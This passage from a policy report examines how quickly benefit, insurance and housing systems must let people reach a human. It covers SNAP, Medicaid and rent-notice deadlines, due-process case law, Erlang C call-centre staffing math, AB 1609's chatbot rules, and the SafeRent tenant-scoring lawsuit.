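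In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed deadlines for more drug requests, starting in October 2027. Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace would have 24 hours for urgent drug requests and 72 hours for standard ones. In Medicaid, the proposal would cover drugs that the existing 24-hour rule does not. These payers would also have to give the prescriber a specific reason for a refusal, which shortens the next attempt. Employers' health plans follow separate Labor Department rules, which allow up to 72 hours for an urgent claim.

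### Hypothetical case 2: a failed card and three days of food

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a father's SNAP card fails at the supermarket checkout. The card is damaged, but his benefit is still in the account. He has food at home until 6 p.m. on Monday, so H is 72 hours.

States must put a replacement card in the post or have it ready for collection within two business days of the report, under a rule from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. For a card in the post, this deadline ends too early in the process, because the family cannot buy food until the card arrives. In Oklahoma the contractor mails the card by the next business day, but delivery takes seven to ten calendar days, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Replacement of lost, stolen, or destroyed electronic benefit transfer (EBT) cards* (2023). With an hour to handle the report and seven days (168 hours) for the card to arrive:

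R < 72 − 1 − 168 = −97 hours

Even if someone answered at once, the father's replacement card would come about four days late. According to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *EBT QUEST Card* (2021), a replacement should arrive within five working days, so he would probably get his on the following Friday.

Both states can also issue cards locally. Oklahoma's county offices can print one the same day, but only in limited circumstances, such as when a homeless person uses the office as a mailing address. The county director has to approve some of these requests. If the father's office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, he will have nine hours of food left when it opens. Checking his identity and approving the card takes about an hour, and he needs four hours to travel to the office and collect it.

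R < 9 − 1 − 4 = 4 hours

Arizona lets people report a broken card to an automated phone line. This step does not need a human, since a machine that answers immediately is better than an operator with a queue. The cardholder needs a person when a card might be printed locally, because the director decides that case by case.

Some card problems take longer to fix. New Hampshire allows ten business days to investigate a transaction that failed because of a system error, according to New Hampshire DHHS's *What Benefits May Be Replaced* (2023). The state adjusts the household's account only when the investigation ends, which could be two weeks after the family tried to buy food.

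### SNAP's deadlines

The card might also fail because the state has closed the case, and the father would then need a decision on his eligibility. If he has to apply again, SNAP rules require the state to get benefits to most eligible households within 30 days and to the poorest within seven.

These deadlines rightly end when the household can spend its benefits. By the last day, it must have an active card, a PIN and benefits in its account, according to a USDA Food and Nutrition Service guide (2024). The state must therefore complete the interview, make the decision and deliver the card within a single period, and time lost to unanswered calls counts against the state's deadline.

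Under *7 CFR § 273.2* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a household can get the seven-day service if it has less than $150 in monthly gross income and no more than $100 in cash and savings. It also qualifies if its income and savings together are less than its monthly rent and utilities, or if it is a destitute migrant or seasonal farmworker household with no more than $100 in cash and savings. The state must verify the applicant's identity, but it cannot delay the benefit past the seventh day to verify other facts. It can check those later, which makes D much shorter.

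The family in the hypothetical case has three days of food, so even a seven-day deadline is too long. A state could comply with federal law and still leave them without SNAP for four days after their food runs out, though they might use a food bank or borrow money.

The seven-day service also depends on correct initial screening. If the state's staff or software misses a household that qualifies, the seven days start when the state discovers the mistake, not when the household applied. An applicant who cannot reach anyone to point out the error may therefore wait weeks for a service meant to take seven days.

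SNAP applicants who are refused seven-day service have an unusually fast way to challenge the decision. *7 CFR § 273.15* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires the state to offer them a meeting, scheduled within two working days, with a supervisor or the agency's director. This comes close to requiring a reachable human for food benefits, because applicants can quickly meet someone with authority. But the rule covers only this type of dispute, and applicants have to know that the meeting is available.

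The ordinary hearing is far slower. The state has 60 days to hold it and announce the decision, and usually another 10 to pay any increase. Someone who receives the average benefit could lose about $440 in those 70 days. In states with local hearings, the limit is 45 days, followed by up to 45 more if the household appeals to the state.

If the state delays an application, federal rules generally require it to keep the application open at day 30 instead of denying it. The state must also pay an eligible household back to the month it applied. Missouri's software denied applications on day 30 without counting the applicant's failed calls. Back payment arrives too late to prevent hunger, although it can help repay money a family borrowed for food.

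Many states already miss their deadlines for delivering food benefits. In April 2025, USDA (2025) told governors that 33 of 53 state agencies were out of compliance on how long they took to process SNAP applications, and 20 were out of compliance on renewals. A new time limit for answering the phone would have to work in these same offices.

### Hypothetical case 3: a five-day notice to pay or leave

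On a Wednesday evening, a tenant receives a notice to pay the rent within five days or leave. She has already paid, but the landlord's portal credited the money to another tenant. The five days include a weekend, so the landlord's accounts staff work on only three of them.

Someone needs a working day to trace the payment, and another to correct the ledger and withdraw the notice in writing.

R < 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 working day

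If the notice spends two days in the post, the tenant has no time left to wait for an answer. Even with the full five days, she has little time to find a lawyer or borrow the rent if the landlord refuses.

The length of these notices depends on the state. Arizona and Illinois allow five-day notices for unpaid rent. California allows three days, excluding weekends and court holidays, so a tenant there gets the same three working days as the woman in this case. New York requires 14 days. The CARES Act, a 2020 federal law, requires 30 days for some federally backed properties, though courts disagree about how far the requirement still applies.

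A tenant does not lose her home when the notice ends. In Arizona, the landlord can then file an eviction case, and the court holds the hearing three to six days after issuing the summons. If the landlord wins, the court normally waits at least five more days before ordering her removal. The earliest lockout is about 13 days after the landlord gives notice, so if lockout is the only harm that counts, she has longer than the notice period to get a ledger corrected.

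An eviction filing is itself harmful because it can add legal costs to the debt and create a court record that screening companies collect. That record may remain after the landlord finds the missing payment. A response-time limit for rent should therefore be short enough for someone to fix the error before the landlord files.

A housing voucher pays part of a low-income tenant's rent, and a local housing authority runs the programme under federal rules. Before the authority stops a family's voucher payments because of something the family did or failed to do, it must offer a hearing under section 982.555 of the federal housing regulations. The regulations set no deadline in days and require only that the authority proceed with the hearing "in a reasonably expeditious manner". This is vague, but less dangerous than usual because the payments continue in the meantime.

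This protection is weaker for a mistake about income. If the authority's system raises the tenant's share of the rent because it used an old wage figure, she can ask for a hearing, but the authority can apply the higher share before the hearing. She may fall behind while she waits and receive a five-day notice from her landlord, who may have no power to correct the mistake.

### How the deadlines compare with the three cases

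| Rule | Time allowed | What must happen by then | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid drug authorization | 24 hours | The programme responds | For the insulin, if the patient gets through within 8 hours and the answer is yes |
| Medicaid emergency supply | None stated | The pharmacy can dispense 72 hours' supply | Yes, while the pharmacy is open |
| Medicare drug plan, expedited | 24 hours | The plan gives its decision | For the insulin, on the same conditions |
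| Medicare drug plan, standard | 72 hours | The plan gives its decision | No |
| Federal prior authorization rule of 2026 | 72 hours or 7 days | The insurer decides | Does not cover drugs |
| SNAP replacement card | 2 business days | The state mails the card or has it ready | Only with fast local collection |
| SNAP expedited service | 7 days | The household can spend its benefit | No, with three days of food |
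| SNAP ordinary application | 30 days | The household can spend its benefit | No |
| SNAP state hearing | 60 days, usually plus 10 for payment | The state decides and pays | Only if benefits continue |
| Voucher termination hearing | No fixed number of days | The authority offers a hearing before payments stop | Yes, while payments continue |

Deadlines are shortest for medicine, although they vary with the patient's insurance. Food and housing procedures are slow, which is tolerable only when the household keeps its existing food benefits or housing until the procedures finish.

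### Keeping the benefit during a challenge

Continued benefits are payments that a recipient keeps receiving while challenging a decision to cut or stop them. The US Supreme Court gave them a constitutional basis in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been ending welfare payments after seven days' notice. Recipients could object in writing, but they could not get an in-person hearing until after the payments had stopped.

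The Court ruled that the city had to offer the hearing before stopping aid. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". He also reasoned that someone looking for food every day is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. The Court accepted that the city would spend more on hearings and on payments to some people who turned out to be ineligible.

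Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability benefits before a hearing. The decision set out the three-part test that the appeals court later used in the Missouri case. In weighing the risk of a wrong decision, courts also ask how far extra procedure would reduce it. A common simplification turns the test into another inequality, in which extra procedure is worthwhile if

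ΔP × L > B

ΔP is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, L is the loss from a mistake, and B is the cost of the procedure. Suppose that letting people talk to a caseworker before their food benefits stop would prevent 50 wrongful cuts in every 1,000 planned. If each mistake costs a person $440 during a 70-day wait, the conversations would prevent $22,000 in losses. That would justify spending up to $22 on each planned cut, before counting hunger or missed rent.

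The Court did not reduce the test to money, and the formula makes the weighing look more exact than it is. Speed matters in the formula because L grows with each day of waiting. The Court also treated the possible length of a wrongful loss as relevant.

George Eldridge lost mainly because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. The Court assumed that people who lost them might have other income or could apply for welfare. It also thought mistakes were less likely in disability cases, which relied on medical reports, than in welfare cases that depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. The case is a reason not to set time limits by type of programme alone, because people may be paying for basic needs with a benefit that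 is not meant for them.

SNAP's rules on continued benefits follow *Goldberg* closely. Federal regulations (eCFR) normally require the state to send notice at least 10 days before it cuts or stops a benefit. If the household asks for a hearing within that period, its benefits continue at the old level. The state must assume the household wants this unless the household has clearly declined.

For these households, the inequality becomes much easier to satisfy. The 60-day hearing no longer has to fit into the three days before the food runs out. Only the request has to be on time:

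R < N − M

If a 10-day notice spends four days in the post, the household has six days left to ask for a hearing. If it asks in time, the rest of the procedure can take weeks without interrupting its food benefits.

A request to appeal can be oral, and any "clear expression" of that wish is enough. If a caller tells an operator that a benefit cut is wrong and asks to challenge it, the state must start the appeal procedure. If the line plays a recording and disconnects, nobody hears the request. It is unclear whether telling a chatbot would count. A household that misses the deadline for good cause can still have its benefits reinstated, and a record of failed calls could help prove good cause.

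Continued SNAP benefits have several exceptions:

- They stop when the certification period, the time for which the state approved the household, runs out. People who lose SNAP at renewal, as many did in Indiana, therefore have much less protection than people whose benefits stop midway.
- They can stop if the hearing officer finds that the household is only disputing what the law means and is wrong about it.
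- They can stop if another change affects the household and it does not challenge that change as well.
- In California, they can stop if the household admits that it did not return its semi-annual report, as CalFresh Guide's *Continuing benefits while waiting for a fair hearing* explains.

Medicaid has similar rules. The state generally gives 10 days' notice of a change, and a person who requests a hearing before it takes effect keeps their coverage until the decision. In plans run by private insurers, the member must ask for the service to continue, and the insurer's original authorization must not have expired. The woman in the insulin case would not meet the second condition because her authorization expired before the refill, but the emergency supply would still protect her.

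### The risk of repayment

A household that loses its SNAP hearing has to repay the benefits it received during the challenge. Two months of average benefits for a family of four come to about $1,500. According to Connecticut's guidance, the state also seeks repayment if the household withdraws its request before the hearing. Medicaid programmes can also try to recover the cost of services provided during a challenge, which could be much more than $1,500 for an expensive drug.

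The risk may deter people who are right but unsure of it. Someone who cannot find out why the benefit is stopping has to guess whether the state made a mistake, with two months of groceries at stake. An early conversation with a caseworker would help. If the wages on file belong to someone else, the caseworker can correct the record and no debt arises. If the household does earn too much, it can decline the continued benefits.

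Continued benefits also cost the public money when an ineligible household cannot repay them. This cost comes as much from slow hearings as from the protection itself. A state that decided these cases in 15 days instead of 60 would pay out a quarter as much in disputed benefits.

### New applicants

Someone applying for the first time has no benefit to continue. Justice Hugo Black warned in his *Goldberg* dissent that if governments could not easily remove people from the welfare rolls, they would investigate applicants for longer before admitting them, leaving the applicants destitute in the meantime.

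SNAP's seven-day service is a partial answer because it pays benefits first and checks most of the facts later. Holmes and Davis, the Missouri plaintiffs, were also applicants, so the 2026 appeals court ruling shows that due process can protect people before they receive benefits. That protection covers access to the interview, but it does not provide food while they wait for one.

State Medicaid agencies normally have 45 days to decide an application, or 90 if it depends on a disability. Medicaid can then pay for care the person received in the three months before applying, although a 2025 law cuts this to one or two months for applications made from January 2027. Retroactive coverage doesn't help someone who skipped their medicine because they couldn't afford it. A new applicant also has no right to Medicaid's 72-hour emergency supply of medicine.

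A rental applicant whose screening report shows a wrong eviction record must get it corrected before the landlord chooses someone else, which may happen the same afternoon. People with a new housing voucher must also find a home before it expires, and they normally get at least 60 days. If they dispute a screening report and the company takes the full 30 days to investigate, they lose half of a 60-day search period. A landlord could hold the flat for a day or two while the company checks the record, but this would delay the next applicant and cost the landlord rent if the record turned out to be right.

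### Response times that follow from the analysis

The limits in this table are derived from the hypothetical cases and the rules above. No law sets them. Each limit covers the total time to reach someone who can act, including transfers.

| Situation | Derived limit for reaching a person | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two days of medicine left, no emergency supply | 8 hours, on any day of the week | A decision within 24 hours |
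| Two days of medicine left, plus a 72-hour emergency supply | The next working day | No public holiday after the weekend |
| Failed SNAP card, three days of food left over a weekend | 4 hours after the office opens on Monday | A card from the local office the same day |
| Notice that SNAP will stop | 2 working days | Benefits continue after a request |
| New SNAP applicant with three days of food left | 24 hours | A day for the interview and decision, and a day to issue the card |
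| Five-day rent notice for a payment the tenant has made | 1 working day | A day to trace the payment and a day to withdraw the notice |
| Rental applicant with a wrong screening report | No fixed figure | The landlord may let the home at any time |

The limit for a SNAP notice allows four of the ten days for mail delivery. The other six can include a weekend, which leaves four working days, and two of those are reserved for a second attempt. The 24-hour limit for a new SNAP applicant would have to include weekends, when most offices are closed.

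An eight-hour limit leaves each department less time to answer if the caller has to speak to several. If the woman with two days of insulin had to go through four, as the patient who needed seizure drugs did, each would have to answer within two hours on average.

All of these limits are longer than AB 1609's 15 minutes, so preventing the harm does not by itself require an almost immediate answer. But they are limits on how long a person can wait for help, and nobody should have to spend that time on hold. A reliable call back within two hours would meet the needs of the patient who has two days of insulin left, whereas a two-hour hold could use up all her phone minutes.

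The results depend heavily on H, the time a caller has left. If the woman had called with 12 hours of insulin left, the insurer's 24-hour deadline would have been too long, and only an emergency supply would have worked. An organisation therefore needs to know how long each caller has. It could ask at the start of the call when the food or medicine will run out, or when the notice expires. Some callers would exaggerate to get help sooner, but SNAP already uses a few facts about income and savings to decide who gets its seven-day service, and leaves most of the checking until later.

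An organisation that controls the deadline could also pause it. Suppose the five-day notice stopped running when the tenant reported a missing payment and resumed when someone answered her. Each hour of waiting would then add an hour to H, so R would cancel out and she would need only D + S < H. A slow answer would also make the landlord wait longer, which would give the landlord a reason to answer quickly. Limiting the pause to tenants who can show a receipt would keep others from using it to delay rent they owe.

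## Staffing a response-time limit

An organisation can meet a response-time limit only if enough people are free to answer. Calls arrive unevenly, so it needs more staff than its average workload would require. Call centres commonly use the Erlang C formula to calculate how many more.

### The Erlang C formula

The calculation starts with the load, which is the average number of agents who would be busy at any moment if every caller got through:

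a = λh

λ is the number of calls arriving per minute, and h is the average number of minutes an agent spends on each call, including any notes afterwards. If c is the number of agents on the phones, and c is larger than a, the chance that a caller waits longer than t minutes is

P(W > t) = C × e^(−(c − a)t/h)

W is the caller's wait, and e is a constant of about 2.718. C is the chance that every agent is busy when the call arrives:

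C = X / (X + Y)

X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

Y = 1 + a + a^2/2! + a^3/3! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

An exclamation mark after a number means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Adding one person can cut long waits sharply because the number of spare agents, c − a, is in the exponent.

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that their lengths vary at random, and that callers wait in order until someone answers. It also assumes a single type of call and a single type of agent, as *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) explains. Real offices are busier on some days than others, and some staff can't handle every kind of call.

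Real callers also hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a heavily loaded call centre where the average wait fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 because 3.1 percent of callers gave up. A later formula, Erlang A, accounts for hang-ups but assumes that those callers never call back, and people who need food benefits usually do. Erlang C also leaves out repeat calls, according to *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013).

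### An office that gets 60 calls an hour

Suppose an office gets 60 calls an hour, or one a minute, and each takes 12 minutes. The load is then 1 × 12 = 12 agents. With exactly 12 agents, the office would have no spare time to clear the queue after a busy spell.

| Agents | Average wait | Callers waiting over 5 minutes | Callers waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8.5 minutes | 46% | 20% |
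| 14 | 2.9 minutes | 21% | 4% |
| 15 | 1.3 minutes | 9% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.6 minutes | 4% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 0.3 minutes | 2% | Under 0.1% |

With 14 agents, C is 0.48 and the exponent is −(14 − 12) × 15/12 = −2.5. Multiplying 0.48 by e^−2.5 gives about 0.04, or 4 percent.

Adding a 14th agent cuts the share of callers who wait more than 15 minutes from 20 percent to 4, so if one of the 14 calls in sick, the share goes back up to 20. Under California's original five-minute limit, it would have taken 16 agents to keep waits over five minutes to about 4 percent of calls. Spain's target of answering 95 percent of calls in under three minutes would take 17.

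If calls rise by 20 percent, to 72 an hour, the load becomes 14.4. Fourteen agents can finish only 70 calls an hour, so the queue grows by an average of two callers an hour unless callers hang up or the volume drops. The office would need 17 agents to bring the share of callers waiting more than 15 minutes back below 4 percent.

### Why larger teams are efficient but fragile

Pooling, which means having one team answer all the calls, makes better use of the same staff. If the office split its 14 agents into two teams of seven, each with its own line and half the calls, about 18 percent of callers would wait over 15 minutes, compared with 4 percent for the combined team. Callers could be waiting for one team while an agent on the other was free. Pooling works only if every agent can handle every call, so staff need more training and access to more records.

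Larger offices need a smaller percentage of extra staff to meet a limit. An office with ten times as many calls has a load of 120, and with 123 agents, fewer than 4 percent of calls would wait more than 15 minutes. Meeting a five-minute limit would take about 126 agents. The large companies that AB 1609 covers could therefore meet a stricter limit in ordinary conditions by adding a small percentage of staff.

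But a 3 percent rise in calls would overload a team of 123 with a load of 120, whereas the small office with 14 agents could absorb a rise of 16 percent before falling permanently behind. Pooling evens out random variation between callers, but it doesn't help when thousands of people call for the same reason.

Mass notices can sharply increase the load. Suppose the small office's agency sends 10,000 letters about a benefit change, and 500 recipients call the next day. Over a nine-hour day, that adds about 56 calls an hour and brings the load to 23. The office would need 24 agents just to keep up, but it would need the extra ten for perhaps a day or two.

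### Missouri's call centres

The *Holmes* lawsuit produced unusually detailed records of a benefits agency's phone lines. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) analysed daily reports from four Missouri call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. Some of the centres also took calls about other programmes, such as Medicaid. The load column below is calculated from their figures as a = λh, assuming a nine-hour day.

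| Centre | Staff | Calls a day | Minutes per call | Load | Average wait of callers who got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 228 | 20.8 | 9 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 52 | 2,932 | 21.9 | 119 | 118 minutes |
| 3 | 72 | 2,397 | 44.2 | 196 | 88 minutes |
| 4 | 51 | 712 | 44.8 | 59 | 2 minutes |

At centres 2 and 3, the load was more than twice the number of staff. Erlang C has no solution for them because in theory the queue would grow forever, though in practice people hung up. The 52 people at centre 2 could finish at most about 1,280 calls a day and answered an average of 1,229, so better scheduling would have gained very little.

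The staff counts are rough. Centre 4 apparently had too few people for its load but still answered within two minutes, while centre 1 had far more than it needed but took four. The number of people logged in probably didn't match the number taking calls.

A load of 119 also overstates how many people needed help, because it counts the same person each time they call. Long waits led some people to hang up and call again, which made the waits longer. The records do not identify repeat callers, so Daw and colleagues built a model in which people who hang up may call again within hours or days. The model also includes follow-up calls about documents and calls to renew benefits. They estimate that only about 623 of centre 2's daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits.

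An agency that ignores repeat and renewal calls can hire too few people. To keep the average wait under one minute at centre 2, the Erlang A model gives 125 staff, while Daw and colleagues' model gives 194. The higher figure allows for people calling back, and for renewal calls from people who get benefits once they can get through. At centre 4, where waits were already short, both models give 58. The repeat-call rates are assumptions, so the figure of 194 is uncertain, but 125 is clearly too low.

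Missouri itself estimated that it would need 400 interview staff to answer 80 percent of calls within two minutes. Daw and colleagues think the state most likely used Erlang A to get this figure, which implied adding at least 150 people. They examined how the state could manage with fewer. In their model, adding 50 staff would be enough if each call took half as long. With no new staff, calls would have to be 75 percent shorter. Calls at centre 2 would then last about five and a half minutes, which seems too short to establish a household's income, rent and members. Renewing benefits once a year instead of every six months would remove some calls, but might require a change in federal policy.

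### A surge at Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, shows how a surge affects a much larger phone line. In early 2025 it had to implement a new law that changed benefits for more than 3.2 million people. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that people who stayed on hold in January waited an average of 1 hour 40 minutes. In March, 29 percent of callers who wanted an agent got a message telling them to call later, compared with about 6 percent over the whole year.

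At the same time, the number of staff available for the agency's national line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the official average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Queueing theory predicts a large improvement from a 25 percent increase in staff when a line is near full load, although call volumes and software also changed that year.

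The official average wait is much lower than the time people spent on hold because it counts everyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who held in June waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

Field-office employees do not serve visitors or do their other office duties on the days they answer the national line. According to the Social Security Administration, agents on the national line served 40 percent more callers from October to April of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of fiscal year 2024, but agents answering the field offices' own phones served 20 percent fewer. Together, they served about 12 percent more. The auditors did not check whether moving staff to the national line had harmed service in the field offices.

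### Callbacks

A callback lets people hang up without losing their place in line. It helps most when the rush is short. Suppose the office with 14 agents gets 100 calls an hour from 9 a.m. to 11 a.m., and then 50 an hour. By 11 a.m., 60 people are waiting, and the office clears the backlog by about 2 p.m. The longest wait is around 50 minutes, which callers can spend at work instead of on hold.

Callbacks don't add capacity. If the same office gets 72 calls an hour all day, every day, its backlog grows by about 18 unanswered requests a day. After seven weeks, the backlog would equal a full day's calls, and the office could no longer promise a conversation within one business day.

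SSA OIG found that 23.8 million SSA callers received a callback in fiscal year 2025. The average wait for a callback peaked at 2 hours 32 minutes and was still about an hour in September. The phone system tried each person three times, and the agency cancelled unfinished requests at the end of each day. For someone with two days of insulin left, a cancelled callback may be worse than a busy signal, because they could spend the afternoon waiting instead of looking for help elsewhere.

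Callbacks suit critical needs if the office makes them. The limits calculated from the insulin, food-card and rent cases ranged from a few hours to two working days. With 13 agents and steady demand of 60 calls an hour, fewer than one caller in 10,000 would wait two hours. The office could therefore meet those limits with 13 agents, its smallest workable team, if it called people back instead of making them hold, though it would still need someone on duty at weekends for insulin cases.

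### Priority lines

An office can also answer urgent calls first. If one in ten callers has a critical need and all calls take the same average time, then with 14 agents, a priority line would cut those callers' average wait from 2.9 minutes to about 27 seconds and raise everyone else's only to 3.2 minutes.

The benefit is greater when the office is overloaded. At 72 calls an hour, the ordinary queue would keep growing, but priority callers would still wait only about a minute on average. No other measure here protects people with critical needs so well for so little money. But giving them priority makes everyone else wait longer, and some of those callers may be running out of food or medicine by the time anyone answers.

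Sorting the calls is the difficult part. If everybody chooses the urgent option, no call gets priority. If the menu is strict or confusing, a patient who says "refill" instead of "emergency" may be put in the ordinary queue. Asking when the medicine will run out is more reliable than asking whether the call is urgent, and the office should let any agent raise a caller's priority.

### Staggered notices

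The agency that sent 10,000 letters could have spread them over ten working days. The 500 extra calls would then come at about six an hour, reducing the load from 23 to 13.1. Fifteen agents could handle that, with about 5 percent of callers waiting over 15 minutes. Spreading out the letters costs far less than hiring ten people for a day, and the organisation usually controls its own mailing dates.

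An agency that staggers its letters also has to stagger the deadlines for responding. Otherwise, households that get their letters later have less time to respond. Homonoff and Somerville found that SNAP recipients with later interview dates were more likely to lose their benefits. Some dates are outside the agency's control. A new law may change everyone's benefit on the same day, and most tenants' rent is due on the first of the month.

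### AI for routine calls

AI agents can answer any number of calls at once, and people who only want to check a balance may prefer them. However, the calls that software can finish tend to be short, so automating a given share of calls frees a smaller share of staff time.

Suppose half of the office's 60 calls are routine and take 4 minutes, while the other half take 20. If AI handles every routine call, the number of calls halves, but the load falls by only a sixth, from 12 to 10. If the office keeps all 14 agents, under 1 percent of the remaining callers, who have the harder problems, wait over 15 minutes. If it cuts the team to 12 to match the lower load, 10 percent do, a larger share than before it introduced AI.

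SSA OIG reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million SSA calls a month in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 300,000 the year before. Some of that increase may be a counting error, because until April 2025 the agency counted the automated menu's responses instead of calls. It is also hard to tell how many callers got what they needed, because the agency's post-call survey goes only to people who spoke to an employee. Of those who responded, 87 percent had their issue resolved on first contact. If the software ends a call without solving the problem, the person may call again and add to the load.

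Daw and colleagues point out that SNAP call-centre staff who work on eligibility must be civil servants hired under a merit system. This rule prevents AI from taking over the interviews and makes it hard to bring in a contractor's temporary staff for them after a mass notice.

### What the extra agents cost

Government eligibility interviewers earned an average of $26.97 an hour in May 2025, and customer service representatives earned $22.40, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) puts wages at 61.2 percent of the cost of employing state and local government workers and 70 percent in private industry. With benefits added in those proportions, a government interviewer costs about $44 an hour and a private company's representative about $32.

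If the phone line is open nine hours a day for 250 days a year, and staff spend a quarter of their working time on training, breaks and other tasks, keeping one agent on the phones takes 3,000 hours of work a year. That costs about $132,000 in government and $96,000 in a company, excluding managers, offices and software.

| Agents on the phones | Yearly cost, government | Yearly cost, company | Government's cost for each extra wait over 15 minutes avoided |
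|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1.72 million | $1.25 million | – |
| 14 | $1.85 million | $1.34 million | $6 |
| 15 | $1.98 million | $1.44 million | $31 |
| 16 | $2.12 million | $1.54 million | $160 |

The office takes 135,000 calls a year, so the 14th agent adds about $1 to the government's cost per call and spares nearly 22,000 callers a long wait. The 16th agent costs the same but spares only about 800. A law could avoid the very high cost of guaranteeing that nobody waits over 15 minutes by allowing a small percentage of longer waits.

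Missouri's problem was much larger. At national average pay, 150 more interviewers would cost roughly $14 million a year before any federal contribution.

### The industry's objection

Businesses that opposed AB 1609 argued that they could not staff for every surge in demand. In April, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) rejected as infeasible both the five-minute limit and the ten-minute limit on total holding time. The coalition opposing the bill warned of "sudden and extreme demand spikes", the cost of hiring hundreds of people, higher prices and business failures. The Reason Foundation argued that companies use chatbots largely because demand fluctuates, and that the bill would make them employ more agents instead.

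The arithmetic supports the argument about demand. To be ready for a 20 percent surge at any time, a company would keep 17 agents instead of 14, which would cost an extra $288,000 a year, and it would rarely need all 17. The cost argument is weaker for ordinary days, when a large call centre needs only a few spare agents. The coalition did not estimate the cost in dollars in its April and June letters. Some of the predicted hiring was also for phone lines that the bill appeared to require online companies to start, a requirement legislators later dropped.

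CalChamber also warned that time limits would make agents rush, which could increase the office's workload. Suppose an office gets 60 calls an hour and agents cut each call from 12 minutes to 10. If a quarter of callers have to ring back, the office gets 75 calls an hour, and the time needed to handle them rises from 12 staff hours to 12.5. A cut of this size saves time only if fewer than one caller in five needs a second call. The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies on whether they solve the customer's problem, which would discourage rushing. Such a standard would also have to count people who never get through, because otherwise a company could score well on just the calls it answers.

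Most of the objection about demand does not apply to the final text of AB 1609, which includes an appointment option, a good-faith standard and a defence for emergencies and unforeseen events. Under these provisions, a company does not have to keep 17 agents all year and can spread a morning's excess calls over the afternoon. But the defence should not cover every surge. An insurer that sends a million renewal letters on the same day would have difficulty arguing that the resulting calls were unforeseen.

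The coalition accepted that the longer time limits and the good-faith standard were improvements, but said they did not settle whether the bill was workable. In June, CalChamber argued that without clearer permission for callbacks, companies might have to "staff for peak demand conditions at all times". It had asked for 48 hours to return calls. It also objected that a single time limit for everybody would make it harder to put urgent calls first.

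Under a strict 15-minute limit for everyone, an agent might have to take a routine call that has waited 14 minutes before an urgent call that has just come in. The appointment option largely removes this conflict, since a company can book routine callers for the next day and answer urgent ones immediately. AB 1609 allows this but doesn't require it.

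## What the person who answers must be able to do

A quick answer is useful only if the person who gives it can do something about the problem. In July 2021 Mary Louis, a renter in Massachusetts, emailed a property manager to challenge a rejection and got a reply four minutes later. The reply came well within the 15 minutes that AB 1609 allows for calls and chats, but it only told her that the company did not take appeals.

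### Mary Louis and the score nobody would override

Louis had applied for a flat in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan screened applicants with SafeRent, a service that scores each person from 200 to 800. Louis needed at least 443, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. She scored lower, and Metropolitan rejected her.

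The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022) in the lawsuit that followed quotes the emails. Louis offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Metropolitan's employee replied that "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome", and invited her to apply again when she thought the result would be different.

Metropolitan had already given Louis the screening company's phone number in case the report contained a mistake. Calling would not have helped much, because she objected to what the score left out. According to the plaintiffs, SafeRent's formula used little rental history and ignored housing vouchers, and Louis had a voucher that covered about 69 percent of her rent. She was stuck because the manager treated the score as final, while SafeRent argued in court that it only scored applicants and that landlords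 made the decisions and were free to ignore the score (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*).

The other tenant in the lawsuit, Monica Douglas, had a similar rejection from a different landlord that used SafeRent. Her own appeal letter failed, but the landlord accepted her after she wrote a new appeal with a local housing group. So at least one landlord could overrule the score, though Douglas needed an advocacy group's help to persuade it. For almost four months after the first rejection, she lived in a building where there had been a shooting.

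In July 2023 a federal judge let all of Louis's claims against Metropolitan proceed and rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. The settlement bars it for five years from showing landlords a score or an accept-or-deny recommendation for applicants with vouchers. Landlords will have to judge these applicants on their whole record, according to a news report on the website of the law firm Cohen Milstein. The settlement should help many more people than reversing a single decision would have, but it came three and a half years after Louis's rejection. By then she was renting a flat in a worse area for $200 more a month.

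### The patient whose dogs took opioids

The White House used the case of a patient and her dog to argue for human fallback. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) gives a fuller and less certain account. Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan, went to hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis, and doctors gave her opioids. On the fourth day an employee told her that the scores in her chart were too high and that she would get no more opioids. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

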